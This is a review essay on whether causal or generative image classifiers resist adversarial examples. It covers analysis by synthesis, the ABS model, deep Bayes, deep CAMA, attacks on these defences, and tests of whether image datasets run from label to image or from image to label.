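In place of direct inversion, Kilbertus and colleagues propose search and validation. Their Proposition 1 describes the simplest version. The classifier goes through all possible causes, runs the causal mechanism on each, and keeps one that reproduces the observation. (They write X for the cause and Y for the effect, so for image classification their letters are the reverse of those used here.)

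For handwriting, the causes would have to include everything that shapes the image, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes as well as the digit. The generator g turns a full set of causes into an image. Given an image x, the classifier searches for causes c with g(c) = x and outputs the digit in c. If any such c exists, an exhaustive search must find one. This is true whether or not the training data contained similar images, so the method generalises to every image the mechanism can produce.

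It follows that such a classifier "cannot be fooled". However an attacker changes the image, the classifier returns a cause only after checking that it would produce that exact image. If several causes produce exactly the same image, the search may return the wrong one, but no method could tell them apart from the image alone.

The conditions are demanding. The generator must be the true mechanism, the search must cover all causes, and the observed image must have a cause. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a real renderer (the program that draws an image from its causes) is imperfect and that an altered image may have no valid cause.

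An altered image almost never exactly matches an image that a generator can draw. A digit in MNIST has 784 pixels with 256 levels of brightness each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. A generator with ten digits and ten style settings, each with 100 levels, can draw at most 10²¹ of them. If an attacker changes a single pixel by one step, the result will almost certainly lie outside this set. A classifier that requires an exact match will then return no digit, rather than a wrong one, for an image that any person can read. It would also reject ordinary scans with a little camera noise.

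If the generator also includes the noise in every pixel as a cause, then every digit can produce every image, given the right noise, and all ten digits pass the check. The classifier then has to choose between them by comparing how much noise each explanation needs. If the noise is Gaussian with the same strength in every pixel, the explanation that needs the least noise is the one whose image, before noise is added, is closest to x in ℓ2 distance. This version of the procedure is called analysis by synthesis. It is close to a generative classifier, except that a generative classifier would compute p(x|y) by adding up all the styles in which a digit could have produced the image, while analysis by synthesis uses only the best one.

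### How far the nearest match can be trusted

Once the classifier accepts an inexact match, it can be fooled, but only by large enough changes. Suppose two classes, a and b, each produce one image, and the distance between these images is 1. If an attacker moves the image of class a by a distance epsilon, it is still at least 1 − epsilon away from the image of b, by the triangle inequality. The nearest match is therefore still a as long as epsilon is smaller than 1 − epsilon, that is, below 0.5. An error requires a larger perturbation, or one of exactly 0.5 that produces a tie.

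Instead of always answering with the nearest match, the classifier could use a fixed tolerance, accepting a class only if that class's image lies within, say, 0.3 of the input. It would then label every perturbed image correctly up to a perturbation of 0.3, and couldn't give the wrong label below 0.7. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it may refuse to answer. The tolerance reduces wrong answers but adds refusals.

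In practice the generator is learned, and its images differ from the true ones. Suppose each lies within a distance e of the true image, where e is less than 0.5. The altered image is then at most epsilon + e from the generator's image of a, and at least 1 − epsilon − e from its image of b. The answer stays correct if

epsilon + e < 1 − epsilon − e, or epsilon < 0.5 − e

So a perturbation must have size at least 0.5 − e to cause a misclassification. If the generator is off by up to 0.1, the guarantee shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and if it is off by 0.5, the guarantee disappears. Unlike in the corollary, a slightly wrong generator makes the classifier only slightly easier to fool, provided that the generator's errors stay small everywhere the search might reach.

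Real classes contain many images, so the protection depends on the distance to the closest image that the generator can produce for any other class. A 7 that looks almost like a 1 has little protection. A very flexible generator can also reduce the protection by producing images outside the class. If the model of 1s can generate a convincing 7, it will match 7s nearly as well as the model of 7s does. The generator therefore has to produce all the images that belong to a class and few that don't.

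The guarantee also holds only for the distance that the classifier uses to compare images. Suppose the images of a and b differ by 0.8 in one pixel and by 0.01 in each of 3,600 others. Their ℓ2 distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so a classifier that compares ℓ2 distances is safe from any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. But an attacker with a limit on the max norm can make b the nearest match by changing every pixel by 0.014 towards b, which is 1.4% of the full range. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.84, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A classifier that compared the images by max norm would measure a distance of 0.8 and withstand changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel.

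Goodfellow and colleagues described this same vulnerability for weighted sums. With one image per class, choosing the nearer image in ℓ2 distance is the same as computing a weighted sum of the pixels, where each weight is proportional to the difference between the two images at that pixel. A discriminative classifier that learned these weights would give the same answers and have the same weaknesses, so modelling how images arise helps here only by leading to good weights. With many images per class, the boundary is no longer flat, but a discriminative classifier could in principle still learn it.

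### The search as a weak point

A complete search is impractical for most images. Checking 10²¹ candidates at a million per second would take about 30 million years. Practical systems therefore use an encoder, a network that maps an image directly to its likely causes. A generator, often called the decoder, turns these causes back into an image.

The encoder reintroduces the original problem because it is itself an anticausal predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues advocate using anticausal models to guide the search and the causal model to check the candidates. They interpret attacks on generative models as attacks on the encoder. The attacker changes the image so that the encoder infers the wrong causes, and the generator then produces the image that matches those causes.

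Checking can expose this kind of failure. If the encoder mistakes a 7 for a 3, the generator draws a 3, which matches the input poorly. But the mismatch doesn't reveal the right answer, so the classifier has to keep searching. If the best 7 it finds is farther from the input than the best one available by a distance s, the guarantee in the two-class example falls to 0.5 − e − s/2. With a generator error e of 0.1 and an s of 0.2, this is 0.3. An attacker can try to make s large by choosing an image on which the search does badly, and a large enough s makes the guarantee worthless even if the generator is perfect.

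### Three predictions

The argument leads to three predictions that researchers can test separately:

1. **Causal predictors are harder to fool.** A model that predicts an effect from its causes should make fewer errors under attack than a comparable one that predicts a cause from its effects. The test has to count errors against the effect that the altered causes would really have. If causal predictors turn out to be just as fragile by this count, the direction hypothesis loses its main claim.

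2. **Modelling p(x|y) helps.** In an anticausal task such as reading digits, a generative classifier should withstand attacks better than a discriminative one trained on the same data. The advantage should grow as the generator becomes more accurate and the search more thorough. Schölkopf cites an early test of analysis by synthesis on digits as support for the view that causal predictors are harder to fool. But reading digits is anticausal, so that test bears on the benefit of modelling p(x|y) and leaves the comparison between causal and anticausal tasks open.

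3. **Attacks on generative models work through the encoder.** If this is right, an image that fools a system with an encoder should mostly stop fooling it once a thorough search replaces the encoder. If the attack still works because the wrong class reproduces the altered image better than the right one does, the fault lies in the generator or in the way the classifier measures distance.

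## 2018–2021: classifiers that model how images arise, tested on small images

The first tests of the second and third predictions used handwritten digits and other small images. Their results need careful interpretation because a generative classifier can do well under attack for different reasons. Its model of p(x|y) may be good, it may benefit from searching for causes instead of relying on an encoder, or the attacks may have been weak, which is a particular risk when the classifier uses a search.

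### Attacks on encoders and on cleaned-up images

A variational autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, written z, which stand in for the image's unobserved causes. The decoder draws an image from z. In 2017, Kos, Fischer and Song showed that a small change to an image could make the encoder produce the z of a quite different image, which the decoder then drew. This fits the third prediction, but the experiment didn't test whether a thorough search would have resisted the attack.

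Kilbertus and colleagues cited two defences that use a generative model to clean up an image before an ordinary network classifies it. PixelDefend adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable under a model of the training images. Defense-GAN has a generator that produces realistic images from z. It searches for the z whose image is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier.

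*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner from the same year that found both defences ineffective, and suggests two reasons. Many adversarial examples look like normal data, so there is little to clean up. The network that makes the final decision is also as vulnerable as before, so the attacker only needs a change that survives the cleaning.

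Defense-GAN is an awkward case for the third prediction, because it finds z by searching and has no encoder to fool. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found that many of the images Defense-GAN produced from attacked inputs were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. The generator could evidently produce images that weren't digits, which the final classifier then had to label. Chen and colleagues call the regions of z that produce such images "holes".

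Still, their attack had to make fairly large changes to the images. To fool a version of Defense-GAN that distinguished 3s from 5s, it needed an average ℓ2 change of about 5.6, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. The earlier attack had needed between 7.1 and 11.6, depending on the number of latent variables, so it had overstated the robustness. Even so, Chen and colleagues judged the protection comparable to that of adversarial training.

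### One generator for each digit

Schott and colleagues designed a classifier called ABS (analysis by synthesis) that avoids both weak points, since it has no separate network to make the final decision and no encoder at test time. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one on the images of each digit. Training rewards a decoder for reproducing its images closely and penalises values of z that are unusual under a standard normal distribution. Together, the two terms give a lower bound on log p(x|y).

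To classify an image x, ABS does the following:

1. For each digit, it draws 8,000 random values of z and keeps the one whose decoded image gives the best score.
2. It improves this z with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It compares the ten digits' final scores and picks the highest.

Apart from a constant, the score of digit c is

score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

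where G_c is the decoder for that digit, ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, σ sets how much pixel noise the model expects, and the penalty grows as z becomes more unusual. Classifying one image therefore means decoding 80,000 random candidates and then taking 500 gradient steps. Schott and colleagues accepted this cost to avoid relying on the encoder, which they used only for training.

The score changes gradually as the image changes, so they could derive a bound on how much an attacker must do. Suppose the right decoder's best image is at distance r from x, and the closest image that any other decoder can draw is at distance d. By the same triangle-inequality argument as in the two-class example, and leaving out the penalty, the right digit still wins if

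epsilon < (d − r) / 2

For example, if r = 2 and d = 5, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. The full bound also accounts for the penalty, which can favour the wrong digit.

Averaged over the MNIST test images, the bound was 0.69 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.025. Schott and colleagues compare it with an average guarantee of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko had obtained for a discriminative network of similar accuracy. The bound isn't quite a proof, because it assumes that the search finds the closest image each wrong decoder can produce. If the search misses a closer one, d is too large.

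### Results on digits

Schott and colleagues mainly compared ABS with a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. They attacked both, along with several simpler classifiers, using many methods. Some followed gradients, some estimated gradients by changing the input and watching the scores, and some used only the predicted label. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change found by any attack.

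The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier still labelled correctly. It includes the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. "Rounded" means the classifier first turns every pixel fully black or white.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | Max norm up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
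| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS, rounded | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network resisted the kind of change it had trained on, but it did worse than the ordinary network when the attacker could change 12 pixels freely. ABS, which had trained on no attacks, was by far the most robust in ℓ2 and a close second in ℓ0. This is good evidence for the second prediction, at least for digits and these attacks.

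The nearest-neighbour classifier has no model of how digits arise and only finds the most similar training image, yet it beat the adversarially trained network in ℓ2 by 53% to 35%. Some of the robustness of ABS therefore probably comes from comparing whole images. The learned generators would account for the rest, 27 percentage points in ℓ2 and 44 in ℓ0.

In the max norm, ABS's accuracy fell to 8%. This would be expected of a classifier that compares images by ℓ2 distance, because a change of 0.3 in every pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, far above the 1.5 allowed in the ℓ2 test. Rounding the pixels raised accuracy to 77%, but most of that gain has little to do with generative models, since rounding alone took an ordinary network from 0% to 64%. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so rounding usually removes a change of less than 0.5.

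The comparison also depends on the limit set on the size of the changes. Rounded ABS withstood max-norm changes of up to 0.44 on half of the images, compared with 0.34 for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network looks better at 0.3, the limit it was trained for, but Schott and colleagues note that it would have looked much worse at 0.35.

When an attack on ABS succeeded, the altered digit often looked like something between the original digit and the wrong answer. Some of these images may not strictly be adversarial examples, since a person might hesitate over them too. The ordinary network, by contrast, failed on almost invisible changes. ABS also didn't make confident predictions for meaningless noise, while both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks could be more than 90% confident that it was a particular digit.

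Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared models with human vision more directly in 2020. They generated "controversial" images, on which two models disagreed about the label, and asked people how likely each class was to be present. ABS predicted the human judgements of digits better than any other model they tried. For small photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid, a classifier that also models the distribution of images. No model fully explained the human answers. The experiment measured agreement with people and set no limit on the size of the changes, but its results suggest the same conclusion as the pictures from the attacks on ABS.

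### A stronger attack on the search

The 80% in the table is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of ABS, and there were signs that the attacks were not very strong. Schott and colleagues designed one attack specifically for ABS, which repeatedly mixes the image with 1% of the reconstruction from the most likely wrong digit until the answer changes. Used alone, this attack reduced accuracy to 85%, whereas a general-purpose method with estimated gradients reduced it to 83%. They acknowledged that the lack of gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage, and said they would release the model so that others could attack it.

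Chen and colleagues found a way to obtain the gradients. An attacker needs to know how changing a pixel would change the z that the search settles on. One could differentiate through all of the search's many small steps, but this is slow, and the signal tends to fade over so many steps. Chen and colleagues instead let the search finish, take five steps back away from the solution, and run it forward again for five steps. Differentiating through only those last five steps gives a good approximation.

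They tested this on their own two-class versions of ABS. With 32 latent variables, fooling the classifier for 3s and 5s took an average ℓ2 change of 3.90, which is 27% smaller than the 5.34 needed by an attack based on the mixing method. On a scale from 0 to 1, 3.90 becomes 1.95, but this doesn't correct the original test's figures, because the networks, image size and number of classes all differed. Chen and colleagues still rated ABS as about as robust as adversarial training.

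They also found out why ABS failed. The decoder for 3s couldn't reproduce a 5 well with 8 latent variables, but it could with 32, and the average change needed to fool the classifier fell from 4.85 to 3.90. Restricting the search to values of z that were common in the training data didn't help significantly.

This is evidence against the third prediction in its general form. ABS replaced the encoder with a thorough search, but attacks still worked because the decoder for the wrong class could reproduce the altered image better than the decoder for the right class. The fault was therefore in the decoders, which were flexible enough to produce images from outside their own classes.

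### The same variables in a different order

ABS differs from an ordinary network in many ways, so it is hard to tell which of them makes it robust. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They built seven classifiers from the same three variables, the image x, the label y and the latent variables z, and varied only which variables generate which. Four of the classifiers, which they called deep Bayes classifiers, model how the image is generated and then use Bayes' rule to compute the label. The other three model the label given the image, though one also includes a generative model of the image.

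Deep Bayes keeps its encoder at test time. For each possible label the encoder proposes ten values of z, and the classifier estimates

p(x, y) ≈ average over the ten of p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y)

where q is the probability with which the encoder proposes z. Dividing by q stops the classifier from overcounting values merely because the encoder proposes them often. This is close to the arrangement that Kilbertus and colleagues recommended, with an anticausal model to suggest causes and a causal model to check them.

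Li and colleagues tested the seven classifiers on MNIST and on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The generative versions were generally more robust. Two of the discriminative ones failed on digits after just one gradient step with a max-norm limit of 0.2. Since all seven used the same training method and similar parts, the result supports the idea that modelling p(x|y) improves robustness.

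But the causal interpretation doesn't fit the details very well. In the version that did best overall, z produces both the image and the label, and the label doesn't directly influence the image. That makes z a confounder, whereas in the handwriting account the intended digit causes the image. One discriminative classifier, in which the image affects the label only through z, also did fairly well against the single-step attack. Li and colleagues found that narrowing such a bottleneck made classifiers more robust, so part of the benefit may come from discarding detail, which a discriminative model can also do.

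A further experiment used all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained generative classifiers on the internal features of an ordinary discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy, rather than on pixels. The combination kept accuracy at around 90% and was clearly more robust than the original network. The generative classifiers beat the discriminative one when they used features from a middle layer, but the two kinds gave almost identical results with features from a late layer.

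In absolute terms, deep Bayes was not very robust even on digits. At a max-norm limit of 0.3, projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, reduced the accuracy of the four generative versions to between 2% and 30%. The adversarially trained network tested by Schott and colleagues kept 88% accuracy at the same limit.

These figures also allow a rough check on what the search contributes. Li and colleagues note that ABS corresponds to one of their four structures, the one in which the label influences both z and the image. Their version, which uses an encoder, kept 2.3% accuracy under PGD, and ABS kept 8% under all the max-norm attacks. The search seems to have added little here, and even that difference may arise because attackers had exact gradients for deep Bayes but only estimates for ABS. The comparison doesn't cover ℓ2, where ABS was strongest. A clean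 test would attack the same generators paired first with an encoder and then with a search, but the ABS results include only the search.

### Were the attacks on deep Bayes strong enough?

A defence can seem robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. Li and colleagues reasoned that if this were happening, attacks that don't use the classifier's own gradients should do better, so they tried two kinds. In one, they trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier, attacked the substitute and tested the altered images on the classifier. In the other, they estimated gradients from the classifier's scores. Both did much worse than PGD. The attack with estimated gradients, for example, left the four classifiers of digits with 56% to 79% accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that misleading gradients were unlikely to explain the results.

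The check rules out gradients that are worse than useless, but an attack can beat weak alternatives and still miss many perturbations that would work. In their own tables, adding momentum to PGD, so that part of each step carries over into the next, cut the accuracy of their most robust version from 31% to 5% on digits and from 66% to 38% on photographs. These figures are for the largest perturbation limits in the comparisons (0.3 for digits and 0.1 for photographs).

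*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, 2020) circumvented thirteen recent defences, including deep Bayes. Most of the researchers who proposed those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. The published accuracies of deep Bayes under attack therefore overstate its robustness. The generative versions may still be more robust than the discriminative ones, since a stronger attack might lower the accuracy of both, but there is much less reason to think the difference is large.

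Deep Bayes also rejected inputs that looked improbable under its own model. Li and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of clean training images. On digits, this caught attacks with a max-norm change of 0.3 or more, which people can see. On the photographs, it missed visible changes of 0.1. They attributed this failure to comparing images pixel by pixel, which suits natural photographs poorly.

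### A model with a variable for the perturbation

If an attack is an intervention on the image, a causal model could include it. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) did this with a model called deep CAMA. In this model, an image x has three causes: the label y, latent variables z such as writing style, and a manipulation m, such as a shift or a rotation. An attacker may set m but not y or z. The mechanism p(x|y, z, m) stays the same whatever m is, so a classifier that can infer m should be able to discount it.

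They fixed m at zero for clean training images. They also trained some models on altered images without supplying the value of m, shifting the digits horizontally or vertically and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the aeroplanes and frogs. None of the models trained on adversarial examples.

Deep CAMA could also adapt at test time to the altered images it received, using no labels and changing only the parts of the model connected to m. Fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images was enough to learn a vertical shift. Learning one kind of shift didn't make the model worse at the other, whereas an ordinary network trained on vertical shifts got worse at horizontal ones. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim more than that for unfamiliar manipulations.

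They then tested adversarial attacks, which the model wasn't designed for. An adversarial perturbation depends on the label and on the classifier under attack, but deep CAMA assumes that m is independent of the label. Even so, a version trained only on clean digits was much more robust than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. On the photographs, fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points, except against PGD at a limit of 0.2, which defeated it. Deep CAMA was also less accurate than an ordinary network on clean photographs (88.9% compared with 95.6%).

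The gain from fine-tuning is hard to count as robustness. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all of the attacked images and measured its accuracy on those same images before and after. An adaptive attacker would anticipate the fine-tuning and choose changes that still work afterwards. The advantage before fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, but it was measured under only two standard gradient attacks, and deep Bayes had also looked strong under those.

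One of their experiments comes closer to the causal question. They generated artificial data in which some inputs are causes of the label, others are its effects, and others are further causes of those effects. They gave deep CAMA this structure and let the attacker change everything except the causes of the label. Deep CAMA was more robust than a network that treated all inputs alike, and it lost much of this advantage when they gave it a badly wrong causal graph, so knowing the causal structure did help. But because the attacker couldn't change the causes of the label, the experiment couldn't test the first prediction, that predicting from causes is safer than predicting from effects.

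### From digits to photographs

Generative classifiers did much worse on photographs, even without an attacker. In a preliminary trial, ABS reached 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two of the deep Bayes classifiers scored below 50%, and Li and colleagues report 72.4% for a much deeper generative model. Robustness is hard to judge when a classifier gets half of its clean images wrong.

Ju and Wagner extended ABS to somewhat harder images in 2020. Their version, E-ABS, was more robust than ABS and adversarial training on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs, which are in colour but still show simple shapes with a fixed structure. In the thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, Ju describes two obstacles to extending the approach further. One is that powerful generators can generate images from outside the training distribution, the same weakness that Chen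 and colleagues found in ABS. The other is that it is hard to measure how similar two images are. If a photograph of striped fabric shifts sideways by the width of one stripe, nearly every pixel changes, though people see the same fabric. Ju found that a better measure of similarity significantly improved generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

Fetaya, Jacobsen, Grathwohl and Zemel reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, also from 2020. They proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect adversarial examples. They could train robust models on MNIST, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. They traced the failure to the usual training objective, which maximizes the probability of the training images.

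A model can do almost perfectly on this objective while learning next to nothing about how the classes differ. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a good generative model of that period needed about 3 bits to encode each, or over 9,000 bits for the image. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. But the classifier depends entirely on the small difference in p(x|y) between labels, and small errors in modelling the background can outweigh it. In MNIST the background is blank, so it interferes far less.

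In 2021, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues tested more accurate generative models in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. Their models learn in which direction to change an image to make it more probable, an approach closely related to the diffusion models that later researchers turned into classifiers. They achieved the best accuracy of any generative classifier on CIFAR-10 up to then, and also modelled the images well. But adversarial perturbations still fooled them, so low accuracy was not the whole problem. They were also at best slightly more robust than discriminative networks to ordinary corruptions of the image. Schott had led the work on ABS, and its robustness did not carry over to this much more accurate generative classifier for photographs.

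## 2019–2025: do image datasets run from label to image or from image to label?

The tests on digits and photographs relied on the assumption that the label causes the image. If the image instead causes the label, classifying images means predicting an effect from its cause, and the direction hypothesis implies that image classifiers should be hard to fool. The hypothesis therefore yields no prediction about a dataset until its causal direction is known.

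### Three ways to collect the same digits

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes three ways to build a set of labelled handwritten digits:

1. Someone gives a writer a list of labels, and the writer produces an image for each. Changing the list changes the images, but altering a finished image leaves the list as it was. Predicting the label from the image is anticausal.
2. The writer decides which digits to write and records the labels alongside them. Her intention causes both the image and the label, so the task is confounded.
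3. Someone shows finished images to a person, who labels them. The image causes the label, and predicting the label is causal.

All three cases could yield exactly the same pairs of images and labels. The same training would produce the same network, and the same attacks would fool it. So how people collected the labels can affect a network's vulnerability only if it makes a difference in the data. The independence of mechanisms suggests one such difference, since p(x) should carry no information about p(y|x) in the third case but may carry some in the first.

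The cases also differ in what makes a label correct for an altered image. In the first case, the list sets the label, which stays correct however the image is altered. In the third, the correct label is the one the annotator would give the altered image. For adversarial examples these labels are the same, because by definition a human would still give the original label. A network that misclassifies such an image is therefore wrong in both cases, and in the third it has also failed to learn the mechanism that produced its training labels.

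### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

MNIST is closest to the first case. Its digits come from forms on which census employees and high-school students copied printed digits into boxes, so the label existed before the image. People later checked the labels by eye, so MNIST also fits the third case slightly.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are harder to place. Both began with web searches for the names of categories, and people then discarded images that didn't show the category. The search term came before the annotators' judgement, but it only helped to select a photograph that already existed and didn't cause it. The annotators did respond to the image, as in the third case, but mostly by accepting or rejecting a label taken from the search. *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts CIFAR-10 as anticausal because its creators collected images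 to fit ten labels chosen in advance.

The answer also depends on what y stands for. Suppose a camera photographs a cat, and an annotator looks at the photograph and writes "cat". The task is anticausal if y is the animal and causal if y is the written word. Because annotators are usually right, the same labels can stand for either.

If y is the annotation, there is already evidence against the hypothesis, because Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, which was trained on ImageNet, with a tiny change to the image. MNIST is the most clearly anticausal of the three datasets, so under the hypothesis its classifiers should be the most vulnerable, yet networks can withstand much larger changes on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. This comparison doesn't support the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence against it because MNIST is also a much simpler dataset.

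If y is the depicted object, all three tasks are anticausal, so the hypothesis predicts their vulnerability. But the three datasets then include no causal task for comparison, and the same vulnerability would be expected if direction made no difference.

### Eric and Irma

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a training method that looks for relations between inputs and labels that hold in several environments. The paper ends with a dialogue between two invented graduate students, Eric and Irma, who disagree about whether image datasets run from label to image or from image to label.

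Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf called MNIST anticausal. Eric heard the same lecture but thinks that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because the machine predicts human annotations from pixels and should imitate how people produce them. Datasets often combine several people's answers to make the label nearly a fixed function of the image. If annotators everywhere label images in much the same way, p(y|x) should be stable across environments.

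Irma replies that this would explain why ordinary training works so well, then gives some exceptions. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, nobody produced the label by looking at the X-ray, so the problem may be anticausal. Trying to recover the underlying causes of an image without any labels may also be an anticausal problem.

Eric's argument explains high clean accuracy but makes adversarial examples more puzzling, because a network that had learned how people label images wouldn't change its answer after a perturbation that people ignore. Irma later suggests that networks learn something else because training tends to find simple solutions, and an accidental correlation is often simpler than the real phenomenon. For example, a network may rely on green texture to recognise cows. This explanation applies equally to causal and anticausal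 tasks.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses an experiment to show that one image can contain both causes and effects of its label. The researchers labelled MNIST digits by whether they were below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green to match its label, except in 20% of cases in one training set and 10% in the other. So the digit's shape was a cause of the label, and its colour was an effect. An ordinary network relied mostly on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% on a test set where 90% of the colours were exceptions. The paper's method reached 66.9% on that test set, where a classifier that ignored colour could average at most 75%.

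In this experiment, colour, an effect of the label, was the fragile input, and shape, its cause, was the reliable one, which fits the direction hypothesis. But the test set reversed the colours, a large and obvious change. The experiment didn't include small perturbations, and a network that uses only shape is still vulnerable to them.

### Traces of direction in photographs

Researchers can also look for the causal direction in the data. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) trained a network on artificial data to predict which of two variables is the cause from their scatterplot. It was right for 79% of 100 real pairs, compared with 75% for the previous best method.

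They then applied it to photographs of 20 kinds of object. They used one network to extract 512 features from each photograph and a second network to compute a score for each kind of object from such features. They used the direction finder to classify each feature as an apparent cause or effect of the object's score. Separately, they blacked out either the object or its surroundings and measured how much each feature changed.

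They expected effects to lie mostly within the object, because the presence of a car causes wheels to be present. The surroundings could be either causes or effects, since roads lead to cars being present but cars cast shadows. The results agreed: for all 20 kinds of object, the 1% of features that looked most like effects were more strongly linked to the object than the 1% that looked most like causes. With the top 20% of features, this held for 16 of the 20. Features of the surroundings showed no consistent pattern, and replacing the direction finder with plain correlation gave no similar result.

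This gives some support to treating the depicted object as the cause. But the top 1% is only about five features, and a ranking doesn't show that most features are effects. The finding is also unrelated to how people labelled the photographs. A network computed the object's score from the features, so inside the computer the features caused the score. In the conference version of the paper, Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat the features and the score as stand-ins for things in the scene, and they contrast their work with Chalupka and colleagues' study of which pixel changes alter the label.

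Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who include Schölkopf, also reach a conclusion about robustness that fits awkwardly with the direction hypothesis. They suggest that features which are effects of an object may help to detect it reliably whatever its surroundings. Wheels are a better sign of a car than a road is, even though the road is the cause. In the coloured digits, the cause was the more reliable sign. Reliability seems to depend on whether the particular relation persists, and direction alone doesn't determine that.

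### A test that adds noise to the labels

Yao and colleagues developed a method for deciding the direction of a whole dataset, including image datasets with labelling errors. It uses the principle that p(x) carries information about p(y|x) only if the task isn't causal. The method has four steps:

1. An algorithm groups the inputs into as many clusters as there are classes, without seeing the labels.
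2. Each cluster receives one of the labels, matched so that the clusters agree with the recorded labels as well as possible.
3. The researchers flip some of the recorded labels at random, at 20 noise levels between 0 and 0.5, and measure how often the clusters and the labels disagree at each level.
4. They fit a straight line to these results. If its slope differs significantly from zero over 30 repetitions, they call the dataset anticausal, and otherwise causal.

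Suppose there are C classes, and the clusters disagree with the recorded labels on a share D of the inputs. If every label has the same probability ρ of changing to one of the other classes, chosen evenly, the expected disagreement becomes

D + ρ (1 − C·D / (C − 1))

If the clusters are no better than random guesses, D is (C − 1)/C, so the bracket is zero and the line is flat. With ten classes and a disagreement D of 10%, the slope is about 0.89, because most of the flipped labels matched their cluster before the flip. The actual method flips labels with a higher probability for some inputs than for others, so that it can detect clusters that are informative in some regions even if they look random on average.

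The method assumes that mechanisms are independent and that no hidden variable causes both the input and the label. It also needs a clustering algorithm that suits the data, and using more clusters than classes led to wrong results on artificial causal data. Labelling errors must also be spread evenly across the wrong classes. Real annotators are more likely to confuse cats with dogs than with lorries, and Yao and colleagues say that such errors need correcting before the method is applied.

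A stronger assumption is that clusters can't predict the label in a causal task. This can fail. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and causes the label, which is "high" whenever x is above 0.7. Two clusters will split the range at 0.5. They disagree with the label only between 0.5 and 0.7, so D is 0.2 and the slope is 0.6. The method would classify this task as anticausal, even though x causes the label and the threshold doesn't depend on the distribution of x.

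The published results show the same tendency. Yao and colleagues tested each non-image dataset in ten versions, nine of them with added label errors. The method was right 96.2% of the time on anticausal datasets but only 51.6% on causal ones. Without the artificial causal dataset, its accuracy on causal datasets falls to 42%. The other methods they tried did even worse on the causal datasets.

One failure closely resembles the problem with images. The dataset's inputs are symptoms, and its label is a classification of the disease. Yao and colleagues list it as causal because the symptoms determine the classification, but their method classified it as anticausal in all ten versions. They suggest that a hidden common cause explains this result. The disease itself is an obvious candidate, since it causes the symptoms and someone then works out the diagnosis from them, much as a cat causes a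 photograph and someone works out the label from it.

The result was anticausal for every image dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, five further sets of labels for its images (together called CIFAR-10N) and Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes from online shops. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, produced the CIFAR-10N labels by looking at finished images, so as a record of annotation CIFAR-10N belongs to the third case and is causal. Yao and colleagues instead treat the workers' answers as error-prone readings of the true class and ask how the image relates to that class.

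Their appendix describes Clothing1M as causal because the image determines the class, but this contradicts the method's result. The dataset may be neither causal nor anticausal, since its labels come from sellers' descriptions and the garment causes both the photograph and the description.

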